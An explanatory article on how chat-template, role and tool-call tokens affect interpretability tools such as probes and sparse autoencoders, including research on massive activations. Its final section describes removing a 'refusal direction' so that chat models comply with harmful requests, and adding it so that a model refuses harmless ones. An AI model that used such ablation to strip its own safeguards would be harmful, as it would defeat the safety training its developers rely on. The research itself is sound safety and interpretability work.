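# Chat-template, role and tool-call tokens in the interpretability of language models

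## Chat templates, activations and the tools that read them

A chat template is a fixed pattern for turning a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model reads and continues. Tokens are the units a language model works on, such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. The template puts extra tokens around each message, which let the model tell the speakers apart. A formatting token is any token that the template adds. Formatting tokens mark where each turn starts and ends, name the role (system, user or assistant), and enclose calls to outside tools and the results that come back.

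Interpretability is the study of what can be learned about a model's computation from its internal numbers. Researchers train small tools to do this, many of them on ordinary web text, which contains almost no formatting tokens. Every conversation with a chat model or agent contains these tokens. This raises the question of whether a model's internal states at formatting tokens are so different from those at ordinary text that a tool trained on plain text would misread them.

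### One agent conversation as the model receives it

Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the guide to an open-weight model family, includes a short example of a tool call. The system prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant and declares a tool that looks up temperatures. The user asks how warm it is in London, the model calls the tool, the tool returns 15 degrees and sunshine, and the model reports this to the user. The same conversation is easiest to follow in the template of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family, because each step has its own turn.

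Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes a turn as a reserved opening marker, the role name, a line break, the text and a reserved closing marker. The London conversation has five such turns. In the system turn, the template adds a description of the function and instructions for calling it. The instructions include the tool-call markers in an example, so the markers appear in the sequence before the model has called anything. The user's turn contains only the question. In the third turn, under the role name *assistant*, the model writes the opening tool-call marker, the name of the function with "London" as its argument, and the closing marker. The application runs the function and puts the result between two tool-result markers in a fourth turn. This turn has the role name *user* because Qwen treats tool results as a special kind of user message. The fifth turn is the assistant's reply.

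Excluding line breaks, that makes 19 formatting tokens for a five-word question: five opening markers, five closing markers, five role names, a pair of markers around the call and a pair around the result. The system turn's instructions contain four more tool-call markers.

The turn markers and tool markers are reserved tokens. Each is a single entry in the vocabulary with its own number, however many characters it takes to print. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a Hugging Face forum thread, lists the entries for one Qwen tokenizer. The turn markers are numbered 151644 and 151645, the tool-call pair 151657 and 151658, and the tool-result pair 151665 and 151666. The list includes no role names. The words *user* and *assistant* are ordinary vocabulary, the same tokens that would appear in a sentence about a user and an assistant.

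OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, confirms the distinction. The reserved markers have token numbers between 200002 and 200012. The guide also prints the token numbers of a short exchange about 2 + 2. Matching them to the text shows that *assistant* is 173781 and that *analysis* and *final*, the names of two output channels, are 35644 and 17196, so all three are ordinary words in positions the format reserves.

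The set of reserved markers also changes between versions. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens. Earlier Qwen models had 3 control tokens, and two of the new ones are for tools. The list in the forum thread has 26, numbered from 151643. The last four are the tool-result pair and the two reasoning markers, which suggests that Qwen gave those four their own entries only later.

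An experimenter who uses the library's own list of special tokens to select or remove formatting tokens includes the turn markers but misses the tool markers, the role names and the line breaks. Of the 26 added tokens in the forum list, 14 are flagged "special", and the library's list has 13. Neither group includes the tool-call, tool-result or reasoning markers.

Chat templates differ between model families in structure as well as in the spelling of their tokens. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Gemma had different turn markers and no system role before version 4, so system instructions went into the first user turn. Current templates also differ in which role's turn contains a tool result.

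| | Qwen3 | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role name for the model | assistant | model | assistant |
| Place of the developer's instructions | system turn | system turn | separate developer message |
| Tool call | in an assistant turn, between two reserved markers | in the model's turn, between two reserved markers | assistant message that names the tool in its header and ends with a reserved marker |
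| Tool result | in a user turn, between two reserved markers | in the model's own turn, between two reserved markers | separate message with the tool's name as its role |
| Last token before the final reply | line break after the role name | marker that closes the tool result | role name |

The last row matters for experiments because a researcher who records "the last token before the reply" in all three families records a line break in one, a tool-result marker in another and an ordinary word in the third. In gpt-oss, the model then writes formatting tokens itself: a channel marker, the channel's name and a marker for the start of the content. So the application inserts some formatting tokens as input, and the model generates others as output. For a Qwen3 model, writing the marker that opens a tool call is itself the decision to call a tool.

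Templates also change earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI tells developers to replace the marker that ends a final answer with the general end-of-message marker before they store the answer. It also tells them to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep reasoning around tool calls. Google has a similar rule for Gemma 4, and Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how Qwen3's template searches backwards for the latest genuine user turn to determine which reasoning to keep. An activation recorded while the model was answering can therefore belong to a token that is no longer in the input one turn later.

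### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, holds one vector for each token position and revises it layer by layer. This vector is the residual stream activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. It begins as the embedding of the token, a learned vector that depends only on which token it is. Each layer then adds two terms:

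$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term draws on the vectors at all positions from 1 to $i$. The MLP term is the output of a small feed-forward network that uses only the vector at position $i$. Because each layer adds to the vector, early information remains available unless a later layer cancels it. The model computes the probabilities for the token at position $i+1$ from the final vector at position $i$.

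In the London example, the last token before the model's answer is the line break after the role name *assistant*. This token is the same in every conversation and starts with the same embedding. If two conversations have equal length and differ only in the user's question, any difference between their vectors at this line break must have come through attention from earlier positions. The model also computes its next token, whether a word of the reply or the marker for a tool call, from the final vector at this position. The model's structure therefore gives a reason to look for a summary of the request at this token, even though the token has no content of its own.

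Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens that follow the user's instruction post-instruction tokens. Qwen's template has five: the closing marker, a line break, the opening marker, the word *assistant* and another line break. The same five tokens appear twice in the London conversation, once after the question and once after the tool result, because the result sits in a user turn. Their vectors can differ between the two places, since the model still has to look up the temperature at the first and already has it at the second.

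Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at position 1 is the same in every conversation that opens with the same token. Qwen's template adds no start-of-text token, so its first token is the marker that opens the first turn.

### Three tools for reading an activation

The simplest of the tools is a difference of means. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, averages the activations of each set at one layer and one position, and subtracts:

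$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

If activations average (3, 1) over harmful requests and (1, 1) over harmless ones, the difference is (2, 0), so the two sets differ on average only in the first coordinate. Arditi and colleagues used such differences at the post-instruction tokens to find the refusal direction, which controls whether a model declines a request. This direction is a vector in the residual stream, so a researcher can add it to an activation or remove it and see how the model responds.

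A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. It takes an activation $x$ and returns a probability that some property holds:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Training sets the probe's weights $w$ and threshold term $b$. For example, a probe at the last token before a reply might give a probability of 0.9 that the model is about to call a tool. High accuracy means the information is present and linearly readable at that token, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Training also fits $b$ to the token positions in the training data. If activations at another class of token are shifted along $w$ for reasons unrelated to the property, the probe will misclassify them even where $w$ is a good direction.

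Difference of means and probes both need someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, does without labels. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In the TopK version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. A latent is one entry of $z$ together with its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$: the column is the direction, the entry is the strength. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, the activation at the word "London" becomes a sum of at most 32 directions plus the offset, and one of these might respond to the names of cities.

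The usual measure of a dictionary's error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than giving the mean every time. Everything in a dictionary comes from the activations in its training data. If a kind of activation never occurs there, nothing in training pushes any latent towards fitting it.

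### Where formatting tokens get their meaning

Training usually begins with pretraining on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers often then fine-tune the base model on data laid out as a sequence of messages, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes. This fine-tuning is part of post-training (the stages after pretraining), and it trains the model on many examples formatted with the template.

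Web pages don't come with a chat template's turn markers. The characters of a marker do appear in software documentation and in code for chat models, but these cases are a tiny fraction of web text. Qwen's pretraining sequences do contain a reserved marker between documents, but Qwen says its base models don't know the rest of the template. Google applies its formatter to the instruction-tuning examples. It tells people who fine-tune a pretrained Gemma on their own data that they may use any scheme of control tokens, as long as they keep to it afterwards. Hugging Face compares two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, that share a base model but mark the speakers with different tokens. This freedom to choose the tokens is consistent with the markers meaning little until post-training gives them a use.

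It is safer to say that pretraining data contains few or no formatting tokens than to say it contains none, because developers can mix formatted conversations into it and outsiders can seldom check. Role names and line breaks also appear in pretraining as ordinary text, and post-training gives them a second use. Training a dictionary on web text therefore gives it many activations at the word *user*, but hardly any where *user* comes straight after a marker that opens a turn.

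### The size, content and coverage claims

The idea that formatting tokens form a regime of their own bundles together three claims, and each calls for different evidence.

The claim about size is that activations at formatting tokens are unusually large. Researchers can test this by comparing the length of the activation vector, or its largest coordinate, at formatting tokens and ordinary tokens in the same layer. The extreme case is the massive activation, a value far larger than the rest that appears in a few fixed dimensions at a few token positions.

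The content claim is that the model forms or stores its decisions about whether to refuse, whether to call a tool and whose instruction to follow at these tokens. A probe that can read a decision there provides only part of the evidence. The claim also needs an intervention showing that changing the activation at the formatting tokens changes the behaviour, with the same intervention at ordinary tokens for comparison.

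The coverage claim is that a dictionary or probe trained without formatting tokens fails on them. Poor results on these tokens are not enough to establish this, since they might be hard for any tool. A better test is to compare the tool with an otherwise identical one whose training data included formatting tokens.

The size of an activation does not show whether it carries information about the request. The vector at position 1 may be enormous, but it is the same for every request that follows, so it cannot encode a decision about that request. A small change can still be informative. A shift of length 2 at right angles to a vector of length 50 lengthens it only to 50.04, which no measurement of size would pick out. A probe can still perfectly separate activations with and without the shift if they otherwise vary little along that direction.

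Coverage can fail even where neither of the other claims holds. The activation at a reserved marker might have ordinary length and encode no decision, but point in a direction that web text never uses, so a dictionary trained on web text would reconstruct it badly. Coverage can also hold where a formatting token does encode a decision. A decision to refuse might lie along a direction that also represents harmful subject matter in ordinary prose, in which case a dictionary trained on prose would already have a latent for it.

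A very large activation value can also hide how much a dictionary fails to reconstruct. For example, an activation might have a value of 1,000 in one dimension and a remainder of length 50 across all the others. If a dictionary reproduces the large value exactly and loses the remainder entirely, the squared error is 2,500 out of a squared length of 1,002,500, or about 0.25%. The reconstruction scores as nearly perfect even though it has lost everything outside a single dimension, including any decision encoded there.

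## Measurements of activation size at first and delimiter tokens

Residual streams can contain values in the thousands. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found them in the LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon, Phi and GPT-2 families. They call an activation, meaning a single number at one token position and in one dimension, massive if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median in the same layer's output. In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median is 0.2 and the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. For a short sentence, that layer outputs about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. These occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break.

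Massive activations occur in fixed dimensions within each model, but their token positions differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT, they appear only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also appear at commas and other delimiters, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Every conversation has a first token and chat templates contain many delimiters, so these patterns are the natural place to start testing the size claim.

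### How a token acquires a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. They count each layer as two blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP. Before either block reads a vector, the model rescales it to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A learned scale factor for each dimension follows.

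The process starts with attention, where the first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. Its attention output is therefore a linear function of its own vector, and this function is the same in every prompt. In the early layers, it turns the vector of almost any first token towards one direction, $s$. Most later tokens, which mix in information from their context, have almost no component along $s$.

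An early MLP block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. This type of MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, so for a few output dimensions $k$ the result is close to a square:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde{x})^2$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the rescaled input and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. If one token's component along $s$ is 20 times another's, its output is 400 times as large. The affected dimensions share almost the same $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios.

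In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the fourth of 64 blocks, the MLP of the second layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues also first saw them in the output of layer 2. Later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same dimensions, so the large values stay until a late block, the 62nd in this model, adds values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, massive activations appear at block 14 of 72 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. Comparing norms only in the last layer would miss the effect.

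Full stops and line breaks reach the same state through a different mechanism. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned scale factors, so they are unusually long after rescaling. Many attention heads in the early layers then put most of their weight on the token itself, regardless of the preceding tokens. A full stop that attends mainly to itself is therefore similar to a first token, and the same linear function turns its vector towards $s$.

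Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tested the effect of a token's position separately from that of its meaning. They placed every token in a model's vocabulary at the first position and counted how many developed massive activations. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% did. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values. At later positions, the vocabulary's tokens seldom developed massive activations.

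### From large values to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention although its content is not needed. Massive activations help to create sinks through the rescaling step, and the LLaMA2-7B figures show how. The model has 4,096 dimensions, so every rescaled vector has length 64. The magnitudes 2,622 and 1,547 have a ratio of 1.69, and 802 and 477 have a ratio of 1.68, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If all other dimensions have the median value of 0.2, rescaling gives:

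| | Larger value | Smaller value | Every other dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, before | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| Token A, after | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Token B, before | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Token B, after | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

Token A's activation vector is more than three times as long as token B's before rescaling, but the two are almost identical afterward. Rescaling shrinks the values in all but the two large dimensions to nearly zero.

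An attention head scores each token so far by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The rescaled vectors of tokens with massive activations are nearly the same across tokens and prompts, so their keys are too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so it almost always gets the highest score. In other heads, the queries are not close to it, and attention depends on the content of the tokens.

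Sun, Chen and colleagues found that what ordinary tokens receive from a sink is also nearly constant, so it works like a bias term, a fixed value that a layer adds regardless of its input. To test this, they set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text became infinite, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Neither did setting the massive activations to their average values over 100 texts, which left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

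The model therefore needs the large values to be present, but they don't need to vary with the text. This is expected for the first token, but it is informative for a full stop or line break, because those tokens could have used the large values to store information about the preceding text. The result doesn't cover their other dimensions, which could still store a decision.

The size of a token's activations and the attention it receives can also vary independently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. They tracked the largest activation and the sink ratio, a measure of how common attention sinks are.

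| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function on each dimension in place of rescaling | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay in training | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

Heavy attention to a turn marker does not prove that its activation is large. Activation size also depends on the architecture and training recipe, so a result from one model family may not hold in another.

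### The size claim at turn markers and line breaks

Much of the effect comes from the first position, which in Qwen's template holds the marker that opens the first turn. In Qwen3-8B, all but 106 of 151,936 vocabulary entries developed massive activations there. The count doesn't show whether the turn marker is among the 106. In a base model it could be, if its embedding has hardly changed since initialisation. In a chat model, post-training has updated that embedding many times, so the marker very probably has massive activations.

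However, that is because of its position. The London conversation in Qwen's format contains the same opening marker five times, and position gives reason to expect massive activations only at the first. One such token can easily distort an average. If the first of the conversation's 19 formatting tokens has a norm 100 times that of ordinary text, and the other 18 have ordinary norms, the mean norm of all 19 is still 6.2 times the ordinary one. A study that reported only the mean would seem to confirm the size claim for formatting tokens in general.

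Line breaks may also have massive activations, depending on the model. In Qwen's format, the first line break is the third token of the sequence, after the word *system*. A model with LLaMA2-7B's pattern would have massive activations at that line break but not at any later one, including the one just before the reply. A model with Mistral-7B's pattern might have them at several line breaks. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral models with their base models and found the sizes and positions largely unchanged, except that in Mixtral-8x7B the line break lost its massive activations. They mention no chat template for these runs, so the comparison is evidence about what fine-tuning does to the weights, but it doesn't measure activations in a formatted conversation.

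A turn marker in the middle of a conversation separates stretches of text much as a full stop does. For it to behave like one under this mechanism, its embedding must be nearly parallel to the scale factors and make the early attention heads attend to the marker itself. Neither Sun, Chen and colleagues nor Delisle and Tan, whose 2026 study of dictionaries is discussed below, report norms for turn markers, role names or tool markers inside a formatted conversation. The claim about activation size is well supported for whichever token comes first, depends on the model for line breaks, and has not been directly tested for the other formatting tokens.

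### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Large norms matter for dictionaries even if very few tokens have them. If 999 tokens have norm 1 and one has norm 100, the large token contributes 10,000 of the total squared norm of 10,999, or about 91%. Its share of the variance, which uses distances from the mean rather than from zero, is also about 91% if the small vectors point in many directions, because the mean then has a length of only about 0.1.

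The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. In this example, it is the direction of the large token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, using text from Wikipedia articles. The share ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 93% in the middle to 11% in the last layer, which is consistent with the late cancellation of the large values.

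To find which tokens were responsible, they recomputed PC1 without some of them. The table shows the percentage of variance PC1 explains for sequences of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
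| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position cuts the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it changes almost nothing, so other tokens must also have very large activations. Delisle and Tan don't identify these tokens, but another of their experiments shows that the tokens' positions vary. When the researchers replaced each token's component along PC1 with the average for its position, Llama's prediction loss stayed at 2.60, while Qwen's rose from 2.58 to 4.44. Position is therefore enough to predict the large values in Llama but not in Qwen, as one would expect if Qwen's large values occur at delimiters.

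In the Llama row with a start-of-text token, nearly all of PC1's dominance comes from the first position. Without that token, PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after the first position is removed, so large activations must have appeared elsewhere. Sun, Chen and colleagues similarly found that some massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B moved to the start token when they added one. Two templates that differ only in whether they add this token could therefore produce large activations at different positions in the same conversation.

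Gemma-2-2B is the clearest case of large activations belonging to one added token, the start token. The first principal component explains under 9% of the variance without a start token and 77% with one. Removing the special tokens lowers that share to 15%, but removing the first position barely changes it, probably because shorter sequences begin with padding and their start token comes later.

In four text classification tasks, the dominant direction (PC1) carried little information about the text. On average, probes on Qwen-2.5-7B's full activations reached 86.2% accuracy, and probes on activations with PC1 removed reached 86.3%. Probes on PC1 alone reached 38.7%, not far above the roughly 35% expected from guessing.

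### What the reconstruction score hides

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights every direction by its variance. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Delisle and Tan use "content" for everything outside PC1. They trained TopK dictionaries with $k = 64$ on five million tokens of Wikipedia text for each model. These dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly: error along it makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the PC1 term leaves

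$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance ($w_1$), and total FVU is 0.037%. A dictionary that explains 99.96% of the variance therefore misses 33% of the variance outside PC1 (0.00037 / 0.00112), so total FVU understates the content error by a factor of about 890. The approximation held to within 0.2% in all nine models where it was checked.

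| Model | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Top 50 shared between seeds | Top 50 shared with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
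| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The training and test text was Wikipedia prose with no chat formatting, so extending the result to conversations is an inference. The same arithmetic applies wherever one direction dominates the variance. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a set of conversations are formatting tokens with an average amount of content variance, and the Qwen dictionary fails on them completely. The share of variance it explains would fall only from 99.963% to 99.959%, so a high total score on chat data would not be evidence that the dictionary works at formatting tokens.

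### Important latents that do not recur

Large activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries per model that differed only in their random seed. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that latent to zero, and counted it as shared if another seed's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, while about 27 would be expected to have none if the 50 were chosen at random. Four other models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, gave similar results. This is surprising, because one would expect training to find the directions that matter most to the model every time.

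This happens because a dictionary can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. If an activation has a component of 100 along PC1, one latent that points along PC1 can supply it with a strength of 100. Two latents that lean 60 degrees to opposite sides of PC1 can also supply it, each with a strength of 100. Each contributes 50 along PC1 and 86.6 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so training doesn't favor the single latent, and a different seed can produce a pair that leans in different directions.

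If a researcher sets one of the two latents to zero, the other's sideways component of 86.6 is no longer cancelled. This adds a large error in a direction unrelated to PC1 and sharply raises the model's loss, so the latent looks important. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the top 50 latents reproduced 88 to 100% of the increase in loss. These partly aligned latents make up about 1% of a dictionary.

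In GPT-2, adding a small penalty on the strengths raised the share of recurring latents in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. The penalty favors one aligned latent over two leaning ones, because the two need a larger total strength. Dictionaries of an older design, whose training objective already penalizes all strengths, showed no instability among the top latents.

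### The PC1 bypass

Delisle and Tan propose to keep PC1 away from the dictionary altogether. With $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1 and $\mu$ as the mean activation, they subtract the PC1 component, train the dictionary on the remainder, and add the component back at the end:

$$x' = (x - \mu) - v_1 v_1^\top (x - \mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}(x') + v_1 v_1^\top (x - \mu)$$

The model still receives the large values it depends on. The share of the top 50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

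Reconstruction improved much less in most models. Content FVU fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1 to 5% in the other models. The improvement in Qwen comes largely from freeing latents. At tokens with large norms, the standard dictionary had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none to describe the rest of the activation. With the bypass, feeding reconstructions back into Qwen-2.5-7B also added 44% less prediction loss.

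The bypass is only a partial repair. It leaves 11 to 28% of the content variance unexplained. In most models it hardly changes sharing across the dictionary as a whole, and probes built on the latents score about the same. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the most important latents became harder to describe in words. For an existing dictionary, leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking makes the top 50 nearly as reproducible as the bypass does, without retraining.

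### What released dictionaries leave out

Developers of public dictionaries have mostly dealt with large activations by excluding tokens or normalising the activations. According to Delisle and Tan, start, end and padding tokens are excluded in Google's Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2) and Gemma Scope 2 (for Gemma 3), and in Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B). They don't mention turn markers, and the rule they describe, taken literally, would keep turn markers, role names and tool markers wherever the training text contained any. For Qwen, a filter that used the tokenizer library's whole list of special tokens would remove the turn markers but keep the tool markers. "End" token is also ambiguous in a chat model, because the marker that closes a turn can also be the signal to stop generating.

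Excluding tokens by name works only if the large activations occur at those tokens. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, content FVU is typically 2 to 5% higher than total FVU, so PC1 has little dominance left after the exclusion. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is about 2.1 times total FVU, which implies that PC1 still accounts for at least half the variance in the layers concerned. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same rule would miss the large activations, because the model adds no start token and they occur elsewhere.

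Qwen-Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, instead removes activations with extreme norms from the training data. It does not specify the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, each cutoff removed 0.8% of tokens and reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Their test text was in stretches of 128 tokens, so one token per stretch is 0.78% of the total. The filter therefore probably removes the first token of each stretch and little else.

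Dictionaries trained this way fail badly on the tokens the filter removes. At layer 7, a Qwen-Scope dictionary has an FVU of 0.24 on the tokens that pass the filter and 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than always predicting the mean. Delisle and Tan confirmed the cause by training their own dictionaries with and without a filter at ten times the median norm. The filter raised FVU over all tokens from 0.004 to 3.5 in GPT-2 and from 0.04 to 6.4 in Gemma-2-2B. On the tokens below the cutoff, it brought almost no benefit in three models, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it raised FVU from 0.28 to 0.34.

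Extreme norms cause this coverage failure, which would probably affect a turn marker in a Qwen conversation. The marker that opens the first turn is at the first position, where a norm filter removes it. The same marker at the start of a later turn passes the filter unless its norm is also extreme. A dictionary's average error over all opening markers would then combine one very bad reconstruction with several that might be good.

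## Experiments on refusal at the tokens after the user's message

Most of the evidence for the content claim comes from experiments on refusal. When a chat model declines a request, it usually does so in its first words, so the decision has largely formed by the time the model has read the whole prompt. The post-instruction tokens are the last ones it reads, so the decision should be visible in their activations. It is harder to tell whether these tokens hold the decision because they are template tokens or only because they come last.

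### How Arditi and colleagues chose a refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful requests from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for fine-tuning. They computed the difference of means at every post-instruction token and every layer. In a model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, this gives 160 candidate directions.

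They then tried each candidate on 32 further requests of each kind. A good candidate lowered refusal of harmful requests when they removed it and caused refusal of harmless requests when they added it, with little other change in the model's behaviour. With $r$ as the chosen vector and $\hat{r}$ as the same vector scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

$$x' = x + r \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x$$

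In the earlier example, where $r$ was (2, 0), adding $r$ to the harmless average of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the harmful average. Removing the direction turns both averages into (0, 1), so the first coordinate no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe text, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply without such a phrase can still be harmless nonsense, they also used a separate classifier to judge whether the content was unsafe.

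At least one model could still refuse without the direction. After Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in another test set, HarmBench, but with only 22.6% when the prompt included the model's default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). Llama 2's system prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone does not explain the gap.

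These interventions show that the models use the direction, but they give little evidence about which token positions matter. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at all token positions of one layer and removed it at all positions of every layer. They also took their candidate directions only from post-instruction tokens, so they could not have selected one from an ordinary token even if it had worked better.

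### Swapping what the last token reads

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) test the role of token position more directly in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* They argue that safety-trained models rely too heavily on a summary held in the post-instruction tokens, which they call the template region, when deciding whether to refuse. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They tested six models: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.

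They first measured how much the last token of the prompt attends to each region. For every attention head, they subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In every model, some heads attended much more to the template region and less to the request itself when the request was harmful. One head in Llama-3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the role name *assistant* in harmful ones.

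This shift is only suggestive, because attention sinks could also produce it. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so if the tokens of a harmful request match the head's queries less well, more of its attention goes to other tokens. If a turn marker serves as a sink for that head, the extra attention goes there even if the marker contains no information about the request.

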